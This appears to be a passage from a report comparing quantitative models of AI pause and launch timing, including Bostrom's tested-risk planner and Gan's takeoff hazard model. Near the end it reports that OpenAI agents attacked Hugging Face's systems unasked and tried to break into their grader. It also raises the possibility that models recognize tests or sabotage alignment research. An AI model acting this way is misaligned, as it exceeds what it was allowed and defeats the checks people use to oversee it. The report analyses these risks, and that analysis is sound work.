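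Launching at once is a local optimum in this example, better than waiting a little longer but worse than waiting much longer. Binder's bar has the same weakness, since it also depends only on the current rate of decline. Local optima also caused errors in the program behind Houlden's original table of pauses.

Waiting is the better choice only if the slow period is short, no more than about 2.8 years in the example. The planner therefore needs to know roughly when AI-assisted research will speed up safety progress, not just that it eventually will, at least if the planner counts only people alive today.

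### What if early work prepares the burst?

Bostrom assumes that the burst is equally large whether Phase 1 lasts 20 years or no time at all. But how much researchers can do in their first few months with a new system probably depends on how well they have prepared. A team without well-tried tests and tools for inspecting a model's internal workings would have to spend the most valuable weeks of the pause developing them. If so, hurrying through Phase 1 loses part of the burst as well as the ordinary progress.

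How much that matters depends on the starting risk. In the four-plan example, the risk starts at 50% and the burst removes 48% of it in 1.3 years. Bringing the system forward by ten years is still the better plan if an unprepared burst removes more than about 21% of the risk. If it removed nothing, hurrying would yield 34.7 years per person, compared with 37.9 for letting the system arrive on schedule and then pausing.

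At a starting risk of 20%, hurrying is better even without any burst. Launching at once is worth 52.1 years per person, compared with 41.7 for a ten-year Phase 1 followed by a 3.6-month pause with the full burst. Hurrying is better because the model's high death rate, its discounting and the better life after a launch together make the loss from waiting ten years very large.

The break-even rate can also be used to test smaller changes to the schedule. On the default path from 50%, launch happens when the risk is 15.6%, and another year of waiting would have to lower that risk by 3.1 points to break even. A year of Phase 1 research that lowers risk by 5% a year removes only 0.8 points. Preparation for the burst would have to supply the other 2.3, so each additional year before the system arrives would need to cut the eventual launch risk by about a fifth in total. Early years of preparation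 might achieve that, but later ones probably would not if the easiest preparatory work also comes first. In that case, the best plan would shorten Phase 1 without skipping it.

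## What if nobody knows how fast the risk will fall?

To apply the break-even rule, a planner needs the current probability of catastrophe and the speed at which it is falling. Nobody can measure either for a superintelligence. Bostrom treats the level of risk as unknown in an extension that adds safety tests, but his planner still knows how quickly the risk will fall. Gan treats the productivity of safety research as unknown and asks what a regulator could still guarantee. Figures below that are not in their papers are calculated from their formulas.

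### Testing a system of unknown risk

In Bostrom's extension, the planner starts with seven equally likely values for the catastrophe probability: 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99%. Their average is 50%. Whatever the true risk is, safety work then lowers it on the same schedule as in his multiphase model, quickly at the start of the pause and more slowly later.

Researchers run a test each time the risk has fallen by another 20% of its value, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. Bostrom ties the tests to progress because he regards developing informative tests as part of safety work, so tests become rare once progress slows. If the system exists today and ordinary progress is 5% a year, the first four tests come after about 2 months, 7 months, 1.7 years and 6 years.

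By the first test, each possible risk has fallen by a fifth, and the average is 40%. The planner updates the seven probabilities with Bayes' rule, which multiplies each one by the chance that such a system would produce the observed result and rescales them to add up to 100%. A system that started at 20% has a 16% risk at the test and passes with probability 0.84. The overall chance of a pass is 0.60, so after a pass the probability that the system started at 20% is (1/7) × 0.84/0.60, or 20%. For a system that started at 80%, the same calculation gives (1/7) × 0.36/0.60, or 8.6%.

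| Starting risk | Risk at the first test | Probability before the test | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 14.3% | 23.6% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 4% | 14.3% | 22.9% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 16% | 14.3% | 20.0% | 5.7% |
| 50% | 40% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| 80% | 64% | 14.3% | 8.6% | 22.9% |
| 95% | 76% | 14.3% | 5.7% | 27.1% |
| 99% | 79.2% | 14.3% | 5.0% | 28.3% |
| Average risk | | 40% | 24% | 64% |

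One test changes the average risk a lot but gives little evidence about which of the lower risks is the true one. Bostrom notes that such tests can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk and are better at identifying clearly terrible systems.

### Launching or waiting on the evidence

Every twentieth of a year, the planner chooses whether to launch or wait. The value of launching is its average value under the seven possible risks, weighted by their current probabilities. The value of waiting is the value of the best choice one step later, averaged over the possible results of any test that is due. Bostrom finds the best rule by working backward from the end of a long horizon.

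He states that the model keeps the risk aversion of the multiphase version. But his published waits fit the formulas only if risk aversion is removed, life is no better after a launch than before, and later years are still discounted at 3%. Under the multiphase settings, the planner would never wait more than 6.3 years, because by then even a system that started at 99% risk has fallen to 40%, low enough to launch. Yet he reports average waits of up to 8.9 years. The calculations here use the settings that fit his results.

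In the earlier case, where the system exists today and ordinary progress is 5% a year, the burst of progress ends after 1.3 years, and by then the planner has seen two tests. If the system passed both, its average risk is 11%. Another year of waiting would lower that risk by 0.6 percentage points, less than the 1.8 needed to break even, so the planner launches. If the system passed the first test and failed the second, its average risk is 35%. Another year would then lower the risk by 1.8 points, more than the 0.5 needed, so the planner waits. The test results change both numbers because waiting removes more risk from a riskier system, and postponing a launch loses less when the launch is more likely to fail.

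The system passes both tests just under half the time. Otherwise the planner waits about eight and a half years on average, partly because the next tests are so far apart. Even a system that started at 80% risk passes both tests 18% of the time, and the planner then launches it at a true risk of 42%. These results depend on the assumption that a more dangerous system is more likely to fail. If a dangerous system could recognize a test and behave well during it, passing would be much weaker evidence of safety.

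### When testing shortens the wait

Bostrom reports the planner's average wait for each true starting risk. The waits in this table are in years from the day the system becomes available.

| Phase 1, and progress in Phase 1 and 2c | True risk 1% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, 5% a year | 1.4 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 7.3 | 8.9 |
| None, 10% a year | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| 5 years, 5% a year | 1.1 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
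| 5 years, 10% a year | 0.4 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| 10 years, 5% a year | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| 10 years, 10% a year | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 20 years, 5% a year | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 20 years, 10% a year | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

These waits are often longer than those in his earlier table for a known risk. A planner who knew that the risk was 1% would launch at once in every row, but one who starts with an average risk of 50% needs time to learn how high the risk is. To isolate the effect of the tests, Bostrom compares this planner with one who starts from the same seven possibilities but never tests.

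| Phase 1, and progress in Phase 1 and 2c | Average wait without tests | With tests | Average risk at launch without tests | With tests | Gain in expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, 5% a year | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 22.9% | 20.6% | 3.6% |
| None, 10% a year | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% | 3.0% |
| 5 years, 5% a year | 1.3 years | 3.2 years | 20.2% | 17.3% | 1.3% |
| 5 years, 10% a year | 1.5 years | 3.0 years | 15.1% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
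| 10 years, 5% a year | 1.3 years | 2.1 years | 15.7% | 14.8% | 0.4% |
| 10 years, 10% a year | 1.3 years | 1.1 years | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0.5% |
| 20 years, 5% a year | 1.3 years | 0.9 years | 9.4% | 9.6% | 0.3% |
| 20 years, 10% a year | 0.3 years | 0.25 years | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0.1% |

Without tests, only the average risk matters, because safety work shrinks all seven possible risks in the same proportion. Tests lengthen the wait when that average is just low enough to launch. For example, with a five-year Phase 1 and 5% progress, the untested system launches as soon as the burst ends, when its average risk is 20% and the launch threshold is about 23%. Good test results would hardly bring the launch forward, since the burst is worth waiting for anyway, but bad results would delay it by years.

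Tests shorten the wait when the planner would otherwise wait through a long period of slow progress as a precaution. With no Phase 1 and 10% progress, the planner waits the full 6.3 years without tests, but can skip most of the slow years if there are tests and the system keeps passing them. The average risk at launch rises slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%, but the planner is still better off because the launch comes two years earlier.

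The gains in expected value are small, at most 3.6%. Bostrom attributes this to his assumption that tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. He adds that real tests could also help by steering safety work in more productive directions, but warns that tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

### Waiting to learn how fast progress is

The planner in this model knows the schedule of safety progress in advance. Not knowing the rate of progress can be a reason to wait even when the expected fall in risk is below the break-even rate. In the example at the start of this report, a successful launch is worth 1,000 units, a year of waiting destroys 2% of the benefit, and the risk is 20%. Suppose safety work has a one-in-three chance of removing 20% of the remaining risk every year and otherwise removes nothing. The expected fall over the first year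 is 1.3 percentage points, and the break-even fall is 1.6. A planner who must choose a fixed date should therefore launch at once, for an expected 800 units, rather than in a year, for 797.

A planner who can see after a year whether the work has succeeded does better by waiting. If it has, the best plan is to launch after four years, which is worth 847 units. If it has not, launching after one year is worth 784. The expected value is 805. Waiting breaks even when the chance of fast progress is about 25%, which means an expected fall in risk of only 1.0 point over the first year.

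This advantage disappears if the planner cannot tell the two cases apart or cannot stop the pause once it has begun. With tests as weak as Bostrom's, a year might not be enough to tell them apart. The break-even rate for a known rate of decline is therefore too strict when people can learn quickly and respond, and about right when they can't.

Economists have studied related problems. Gan, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) show in *Technology Speed Limits* that an adaptive speed limit offers the strongest worst-case guarantee, however people learn about a technology's dangers. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, and Gans (2025), in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, study adoption while society is still learning about the harms.

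### A danger that grows with capability

In Gan's model, the unknown is how much protection comes from safety research. The model covers what he calls the takeoff period, which starts when an AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when an AI outperforms the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task. It lasts 18 months at full speed. There is no single launch, so the catastrophe probability here is the chance of permanently losing control of AI during this period.

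A company divides its computing power among serving customers, improving its models and safety research, with 45%, 50% and 5% respectively at full speed. Its total computing power doubles every six months. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, and the hazard per month is

(h + k × v) × e^(−S).

Here h is the danger of using a model of the current capability for a month, k is the danger of each further unit of capability, and v is how fast capability rises. Both h and k grow as models become more capable. Each increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard from then on, including the hazard of stronger models not yet built.

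A 75% probability of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. Three-quarters of that hazard falls in the last three months of the period, when capability rises through the upper half of its range.

### When is a month of delay worth taking?

Suppose the company stops improving its models for a month and then resumes exactly where it left off. The pause removes some of the danger of every later month but exposes people to the current model for a month longer. It lowers the total risk if

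m × A > w,

where m is the amount of safety knowledge that a month of research adds, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of standing still.

On the first day of the takeoff period, A is 1.386 and w is 0.00235. In the scenario Gan uses for his numbers, a month of research at the usual 5% share adds 0.0861 to S, which removes 8.3% of all later hazard. A month's pause has a benefit of 0.119 and adds a danger of about 0.002, so the pause lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.117.

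Dividing w by A gives the break-even value of m. The table shows this value as the share of later hazard that a month of research must remove.

| Month of the takeoff period | Cumulative hazard still ahead (A) | Monthly hazard of standing still (w) | Break-even share removed by a month of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| 12 | 1.23 | 0.018 | 1.4% |
| 15 | 1.05 | 0.051 | 4.8% |
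| 16 | 0.91 | 0.088 | 9.1% |
| 17 | 0.66 | 0.183 | 24% |

At the assumed 8.3%, pausing is worthwhile until month 15.9. After that, the model in use is already so dangerous, and so little danger remains ahead, that continuing lowers the total risk. If the company moves the computing power freed by the pause into safety research, it learns 2.16 times as fast and pausing is worthwhile until month 16.7. If it gives all its computing power to customers instead, pausing is worthwhile only until month 14.8.

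Earlier pauses are better in this calculation, which seems to contradict Bostrom's advice to pause once the system exists. Bostrom assumes that research on the finished system is far more productive, whereas in Gan's basic scenario research is equally productive throughout and its results carry over fully to stronger models. When Gan assumes that productivity triples over the period and that half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by the end, the best time to begin a 12-month pause moves from the first day to month 9.2. Pausing then lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 27%, while pausing on the first day lowers it to 30%.

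### From 75% to 40% in a year

A 12-month pause on the first day of Gan's scenario cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The company keeps 5% of its computing power on safety during the pause, and its total computing power stops growing. Exposure declines as knowledge builds up, so the 12 months count as about 7.5 months at the initial rate. This lowers the cumulative hazard by 7.5 × 0.117, or about 0.875, from 1.386 to 0.511, which corresponds to a probability of 40%.

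This is a fall of 35 points in a year. In Bostrom's base case, a year's wait at a risk of 75% breaks even if the risk falls by about 0.55 points, so the fall in Gan's scenario is more than 60 times as large. In Gan's model, a year's pause at the start would break even if the year's research removed a total of 2% of later hazard, which would lower the probability of catastrophe by about 0.7 points.

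However, the 35 points are an input to the model. Gan takes both probabilities from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and chooses 8.3% a month so that the pause ends at 40%. The 40% originally described a system of regulation in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan openly assumes that this system can be treated as a 12-month pause. He calls the numbers judgments rather than estimates, so they aren't evidence that a real pause would pass the break-even test.

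The model is more useful for showing how much depends on how the time is used. Every policy in the next table except full speed delays development by up to a year, and all of them assume that safety research is as productive as in the scenario.

| Use of the delay | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Full speed, no delay | 75% |
| Capability research uses models that are 21 months old | 68% |
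| A cap on the monthly hazard, with development slowed to meet it | 64.5% |
| A pause from month 10, with all computing power serving customers | 63% |
| A pause at the start, with 5% on safety and no growth in computing power | 40% |
| A pause from month 1.5, with research computing power moved to safety | 20% |
| 25% on safety and 7.7% on capability research throughout, with the rest for customers | 16% |
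| A year with everything on safety, then development on the original schedule with all spare capacity on safety | 2% |

The same year of delay can therefore remove anywhere from 7 to 73 points of risk. A planner who considers only how fast the risk falls per year leaves out most of what determines the answer.

### What "0.57 of the fitted value" means

Gan's regulator commits to two limits before knowing how productive safety research is. The monthly hazard will never exceed 0.0492, or roughly 1.6% for each of three companies. No level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival would otherwise catch up.

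The "fitted value" is the productivity that reproduces the 40% figure. At that value, a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of later hazard. At 0.57 of that value, a month's work produces 57% as much knowledge and removes about 4.8%. At this lower productivity, the pause that lowers the risk from 75% to 40% at the fitted value would lower it only to about 55%.

The number 0.57 is the time that safety research needs divided by the time available. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a monthly hazard of 2.82 just from being in use, about 57 times the cap. (The resemblance to 0.57 is a coincidence.) Safety research therefore has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. Even if the company spent all its computing power on safety, each halving would take 2.9 months at the fitted value, because 20 times the computing power produces only 2.74 times the learning. The research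 therefore takes at least 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months, made up of 18 months of full-speed development and 12 of permitted delay, and 17.2 divided by 30 is 0.57. If safety research were less than 0.57 times as productive as the fitted value, no policy could keep both promises.

A productivity of at least 0.57 is necessary but does not guarantee success, because a company that spent everything on safety could never develop the final model. Gan's best policy needs at least 0.69, and he does not know whether any policy would work between 0.57 and 0.69.

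The regulator therefore needs a well-supported lower bound on productivity rather than an average estimate, because the promises have to hold in the worst case that nobody can rule out. Bostrom's planner instead averages over all the possibilities and accepts some bad outcomes in exchange for a better result overall.

Both thresholds stay the same when Gan reruns the scenario with a full-speed risk of 25%, 10% or 5% instead of 75%, as long as the cap falls in proportion. Doubling the takeoff period from 18 to 36 months lowers them to 0.50 and 0.59, since researchers have more time.

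### Learning first, then catching up

Gan calls the policy that works at 0.69 "learn-then-replay." For the first 12 months, the company spends all its computing power on safety. It then follows the original full-speed schedule, one year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so development takes 12.5% of it instead of 50%, leaving 87.5% for safety.

If productivity is 0.69 of the fitted value, the probability of catastrophe under this policy is 8%. Gan compares this with 75% at full speed, but that figure assumes the fitted productivity. The full-speed risk would be higher at 0.69 of the fitted value, and it is 93.5% at half the fitted value.

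Customers receive no AI services for 30 months. Gan measures this loss by the quality and quantity of the services, with diminishing returns to quantity and a discount rate of 3% a year. The policy loses all the service value of the first two years but only 13% of the first five years' value, because computing power keeps doubling and most of the value arrives after the takeoff period. With a 36-month takeoff period, the five-year loss rises to 43%.

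Stronger evidence about productivity would reduce the loss from keeping the promises. If the regulator could rule out anything below the fitted value, the company could learn for only 7.5 months and then keep 39% of its computing power for customers, losing 4.1% of five-year value. This policy would leave an 8% risk, though, compared with 2% under the full version at the same productivity.

Gan does not convert lost services into risk, and he leaves out the people who die while waiting for better medicine. Including those deaths, at 0.76% of the population a year or even Bostrom's 2.5%, would hardly affect the comparison when a year's delay removes tens of percentage points of risk. It would matter a great deal if the risk actually fell by only one or two points.

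The policy also relies on lessons from early models to protect people from much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge became useless as capability rose, the policy would need 1.07 times the fitted productivity, so it would fail even if the scenario's optimistic number were right. Bostrom expects only moderate progress before researchers can study the actual system, which suggests that some of the knowledge would be lost.

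### What if safety research achieves almost nothing?

At zero productivity in Gan's model, slowing down raises the probability of catastrophe. Limiting research to 7.7% of computing power raises it by 5.4 percentage points, because the takeoff period stretches to 30 months and dangerous models are in use for longer at every level of capability. Making researchers use older models raises it by 16.8 points, because that rule causes most of its delay near the end of the takeoff, when the models are most dangerous.

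A 12-month pause starting on the first day still lowers the risk by 4.7 points, even though nobody learns anything. The early model is fairly safe, and computing power grows during the pause, so afterward the company moves through the more dangerous levels faster. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk. The benefit of the early pause depends on Gan's assumption that the danger of each advance does not grow with speed. He acknowledges that computing power accumulated during a pause could instead lead to a more dangerous burst of progress.

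A cap on monthly risk can also raise total risk when research is weak. At half the fitted research productivity, the company must delay 25 months to stay under the cap, and at a quarter it must delay 52. If the full-speed risk is still 75%, the cap raises total risk to 82% at half productivity, because the lower monthly risk adds up over more months. If weaker research also raises the full-speed risk to 93.5%, the same cap lowers total risk to 88%, but the delay grows to 33 months.

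Rules that fix how a company divides its computing power have the opposite weakness. Their launch dates stay the same however productive the research is, so only the level of risk is uncertain. With the full-speed risk again at 75%, a rule that gives 25% of computing power to safety and 7.7% to capability research lowers the probability of catastrophe by 59 percentage points at the fitted productivity, and still lowers it by 15 points at a quarter of that productivity.

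## What evidence is there on how fast the risk falls?

Nobody has measured how fast the probability of catastrophe falls. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, collected internal information from several companies for a report on the risks of their systems, but the report contains no quantitative estimates, as the AI Futures Project points out in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026).

The modelers have therefore had to assume a rate. The table converts each assumption to how far the risk would fall in one year from a starting level of 20%. It leaves out Bostrom's main grid, which runs from no progress to 99% a year and so covers almost every possibility.

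| Source | Share of remaining risk removed in a year | Fall from a 20% risk | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese | 2% | 0.4 points | A guess of one point a year, starting from 50% |
| Binder | 10% | 2 points | An illustrative example |
| Houlden | 10% or 19% | 2 or 4 points | Assumed effects of a six-month pause, continued for a year |
| Bostrom, before the system exists | 5% or 10% | 1 or 2 points | Chosen to make the reasoning concrete |
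| Bostrom, first year of a pause | 43% | 9 points | The same |
| Gan | 64% | 13 points | Fitted to the AI Futures Project's figures |

The assumed rates of decline differ by a factor of about 30. All of them exceed Binder's threshold for future generations, 0.08 points a year. The threshold for people alive today in Bostrom's base case is 1.93 points a year. McAleese's guess is far below that, and Binder's 10% is barely above it. For anyone who counts only living people and thinks the risk is about 20%, whether delaying the launch is worthwhile therefore depends on which rate they assume.

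Forecasts of AI risk do not help much, because nearly all of them estimate how large the risk is, not how fast it falls. Gan cites a forecasting group that put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. A single figure for the century does not show how much safer a launch in 2031 would be than one in 2030. Comparing successive forecasts would not show it either. A forecaster who goes from 25% to 20% may have seen safety improve, but may also have learned that the problem was easier than it looked, in which case waiting did not make the launch safer.

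### What the AI Futures Project expects from delay

The AI Futures Project has come closest to publishing a rate. Gan's figures come from its worked example, in which the chance of an irreversible AI takeover is 75% if companies go through the 18-month takeoff period at full speed, and 40% if the government caps the risk each company may run, with the United States still ahead of China.

The group offers these two percentages "for the sake of example" and does not derive them. It spent about a week on its proposals and says it is highly uncertain about the speed of development and the difficulty of alignment.

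It is also unclear from the numbers how much extra time the cap would take. The group thinks that slowing down in the United States alone could gain at most a year or so, because China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. If the cap used that whole year, and the delay accounted for the whole reduction in risk, the risk would fall by 35 percentage points a year. But the group also equates the 40% with an average risk of roughly 1% a month for each of three companies. At that rate, the total risk reaches 40% after 17 months, about as long as development takes at full speed. Over 30 months it would reach 60%, and each company would have to average less than 0.6% a month to keep it at 40%.

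On the 17-month reading, the cap lowers the risk almost entirely by changing what companies do. That is possible, because the group expects a cap to reward companies for withdrawing a model that misbehaves, using safer but more expensive designs, and spending more on monitoring. The 35 points therefore reflect both more time and more care, in unknown proportions.

The group's long-range plan allows a rougher calculation. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, is a scenario in which governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios for its *First look* that development would take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Daniel Kokotajlo, another co-author and a former OpenAI researcher, still sees a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe under the plan, according to Rodriguez and Cox's introduction to an interview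 with him. Twyman's *The Rest of the Story* quotes him as giving a 70% chance, in the world as it is now, that things go "horribly wrong like human extinction".

The 70% presumably covers all futures, including those in which something like the plan happens, which the authors consider 5% to 20% likely. If those futures are excluded, the risk without the plan is 73% to 84%. The plan would then lower the risk by 58 to 69 percentage points over ten years. That is 6 to 7 points a year, or about 15% of the remaining risk each year.

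That is well above any of the thresholds for people alive today, but the estimate is weak because both figures are one person's judgments, given in conversation, and "horribly wrong" may cover more than "total catastrophe" does. The plan also does more than delay, since it makes all AI research public, lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and has governments verify what the others are doing.

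If the two sets of figures could be joined into one curve, the risk would fall by 35 points in the first year and by 25 more over the following nine, or less than 3 points a year. This looks like Bostrom's burst followed by slow progress. However, the AI Futures Project did not set out to estimate such a curve, and the figures at its two ends are for different policies.

In the launch models, p is the chance that everyone dies, but a takeover need not kill everyone. Members of the same team put the chance of literal extinction from misaligned AI at 10% to 30%, according to *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra* (2026), an article in the Hungarian online newspaper Qubit. With a takeover risk of 75%, that would mean that between an eighth and two-fifths of takeovers end in extinction. If that share stayed the same, a 35-point fall in takeover risk would lower extinction risk by only 5 to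 14 points. This would still exceed Bostrom's threshold of about two points if the delay, rather than the stricter rules, caused a large part of it. Whether to use the fall in extinction risk or the larger fall in takeover risk depends on how bad life under a takeover would be for the survivors.

The group thinks a year of delay is worth more late in the process, when moving too fast is more dangerous and AI systems can help more with alignment research. It criticizes its own proposal for fixed limits on research computing because most of the time gained would come while AI is still relatively weak.

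Its members also disagree about slowing down sharply today. Some think it would clearly be good, while others call it neutral or weakly good, partly because their median estimates of when AI will be able to do all coding range from 2027 to 2030. An early slowdown mostly adds time before that point, and it may use up part of the lead over China. For the members who call it neutral, a year of delay now roughly breaks even, though they agree that slowing down will be worthwhile once AI can do all coding.

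### Is a year worth more than it used to be?

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down would improve safety much more now than it would have in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause, because researchers could make better use of the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models about how AI goes wrong. If slowing down gave developers even one or two more years before models reach critical levels of capability, and they used the time for alignment, he argues that they could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong.

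In the terms of the launch models, Amodei claims that r, the rate at which the risk falls, was close to zero in 2023 and is now large. Bostrom's multiphase model assumes that progress stays at a constant 5% or 10% a year until the system exists. If Amodei is right, the years just before the launch are worth more than that model implies, and the case for hurrying through them is weaker.

Amodei gives no probability, so converting his claim into percentage points a year requires assuming a starting risk. If "greatly" means by half, the risk would fall by 50% a year over one year or 29% a year over two. A starting risk of 20% would then fall by 5 to 10 points a year, far more than Bostrom's base case requires. A starting risk of 2% would fall by only half a point to one point a year, less than the 2.4 points needed to make waiting worthwhile for people alive today. Whether the decline he describes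 is fast enough therefore depends on the starting risk.

His argument also shows only that researchers have better material to study. It does not show that this research has made models safer, or how much of it would apply to a superintelligence. The bacteria comparison could also apply to today's models, since a superintelligence might differ from them as much as they differ from those of 2023. Amodei could answer that today's models already deceive and cheat, so researchers can at least observe the relevant kinds of failure. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would spend the time on alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), testing, and "operational excellence", meaning making fewer mistakes in development. Some of that, such as better procedures, should carry over to a superintelligence even if the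 technical findings do not.

In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on how carefully people build and govern the technology, and that it can be very small with the right choices. He rejects the idea that developing AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable but still wants development to slow down.

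The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Thezvi accepts that careless developers can make the risks much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he doubts that even the best current practice would be anywhere near enough for superintelligence.

If Amodei is right that the risk depends on choices, p follows a different curve over time under each policy. Gan's simulations, which use ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works, give some idea of the spread. A one-year pause with extra safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe by 21 to 68 percentage points, depending on the assumptions. For a cap on monthly risk that also takes a year, the results range from a fall of 74 points to a rise of 24.

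### A fixed system and a moving frontier

Most launch models hold the system fixed while safety improves, so a superintelligence launched after a five-year delay is the same one that could be launched today, with five more years of safety work. In practice, developers keep building stronger systems, and each one may be more dangerous than the last. Delay then lowers p only if safety improves faster than the danger grows.

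Suppose that safety work would remove 20% of the risk of a given system in a year, and that over the same year the newest system becomes 25% more dangerous. A launch risk of 20% would fall to 16% and rise back to 20%. In continuous rates, if safety work removes risk at a rate s and growing capability adds it at a rate a, the relative decline rate that belongs in the formulas is

r = s − a.

The break-even rates apply to r, so a moving frontier raises the amount of safety work they require. At a risk of 20%, Bostrom's base case requires a relative fall of 9.2% a year and Binder's requires 0.4%. If the danger grows by, to pick an arbitrary figure, 25% a year, safety work has to remove 27% a year to satisfy the first planner and 20% to satisfy the second. The requirement under the first moral view is then about 1.3 times that under the second, compared with more than 20 times for a fixed system,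 because both planners need most of the safety work just to keep the risk from rising.

Gan's scenario contains both rates. In its full-speed version, safety research continues throughout the 18 months and by the end cuts the danger to about a fifth of what it would otherwise be. The monthly hazard still rises about 250-fold, from 0.0047 to 1.20, because the models become so much more capable.

An incident in the summer of 2026 suggests that a is not zero. During a test, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. They also tried to break into the program that was grading them. Amodei gives this as one of two reasons he changed his mind about speed. The other is that AI has begun to accelerate its own development. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable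 but no worse aligned group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Less severe incidents have occurred at other companies, including Anthropic.

Amodei's fear is about a, not s, because he assumes that alignment stays the same while capability grows. Incidents like this are also poor evidence about s, because their number could rise if models were less well aligned, if developers gave them more freedom, or if investigators looked harder. They also give researchers real failures to study, and Amodei thinks having these makes the extra time valuable.

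They bear even less directly on p as Bostrom defines it. Even before the superintelligence exists, his p is the risk from launching it, so a more dangerous model this year does not raise p. The new model only brings the launch closer. This means p can fall steadily while the models in use become more dangerous every year, and the Hugging Face incident is compatible with both trends.

Greater capability can also change s. The AI Futures Project expects smarter systems to speed up alignment research, but warns that they may become able to sabotage it and train their successors to share their own goals. Among other measures, it proposes a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old for AI research, which would postpone that danger. If sabotage went unnoticed, safety work would appear to be lowering the risk when it was not.

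A developer could make the fixed-system assumption true by pausing. It would stop building stronger systems and launch the one it has after further safety work, so only s would count. Kokotajlo asked about a hundred people, some 40% of them employees of leading AI companies, how long such a pause might be. Qubit reports that they typically expected a company that had fully automated its research to be about three months ahead of its rivals and to give up about a third of that lead for safety, which implies a pause of about a month.

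## What do the thresholds imply about short and long pauses?

A break-even rate applies to one more year of waiting, but a government or company that announces a pause has to choose how long it will last. A pause can do more good than harm in its early years and still do harm overall if it lasts too long, because a constant percentage decline in risk removes fewer percentage points each year, while people keep dying at the same rate. Unless otherwise attributed, the figures below are calculated from the modelers' formulas.

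### The longest pause that could pay

Suppose that a pause removed the entire risk, which is the most any pause could do. In Bostrom's base case, launching at once gives people now alive an average of (1 − p) × 1,400 years. A risk-free launch after T years gives them the time they live through while they wait, plus 1,400 years for each survivor. The two are equal when

T = −(1/m0) × ln(1 − p/0.971).

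Here m0 is the death rate before the launch, 2.5% a year, and 0.971 is the cut-off for launching now or never. In Binder's model, which counts future generations, the limit is −(1/d) × ln(1 − p), where d is the yearly chance that something else ends humanity. The table uses his value of 0.1% for d. The table's middle column adds a launch date to Jones's growth model, with γ = 2 and a launch that halves the death rate.

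| Risk of launching now | Longest worthwhile pause, Bostrom's base case | Jones's model | Binder's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 months | 1.6 years | 10 years |
| 5% | 2.1 years | 8.5 years | 51 years |
| 20% | 9.2 years | 54 years | 223 years |
| 50% | 29 years | no limit | 693 years |
| 80% | 69 years | no limit | 1,609 years |

Jones's planner has no limit above a risk of 29%, because never launching is then better than launching at once.

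On each model's assumptions, no safety program, however successful, can justify a pause longer than these limits. In Bostrom's base case, a ten-year pause can benefit the average living person only if the risk of launching now is above 21%. His limits are too strict for short waits because he assumes a death rate higher than the current 0.76% a year. At the current rate, the limit is about seven years instead of two if the risk of launching now is 5%. If the risk is 20%, the limit is somewhere between 9 and 33 years, since the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

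### What a pause of a given length must achieve

Real pauses leave some risk, and in Bostrom's base case a five-year pause that starts from a 20% risk must bring it below 9.7% to be better than launching at once. An immediate launch is worth 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years per person. After the pause, 88.2% of people are still alive and the average person has lived 4.7 of the five years, so the launch has to provide the other 1,115. A launch that was certain to succeed would provide 0.882 × 1,400 = 1,235 years, so the probability of success must be at least 1,115 / 1,235 = 90.3%.

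The table gives the highest risk at the end of the pause that still makes it worthwhile, starting from 20%.

| Length of pause | Bostrom's base case | The same, current death rate | Jones's model | Binder's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 18.0% | 19.5% | 19.7% | 19.9% |
| 2 years | 16.0% | 18.9% | 19.5% | 19.8% |
| 5 years | 9.7% | 17.3% | 18.7% | 19.6% |
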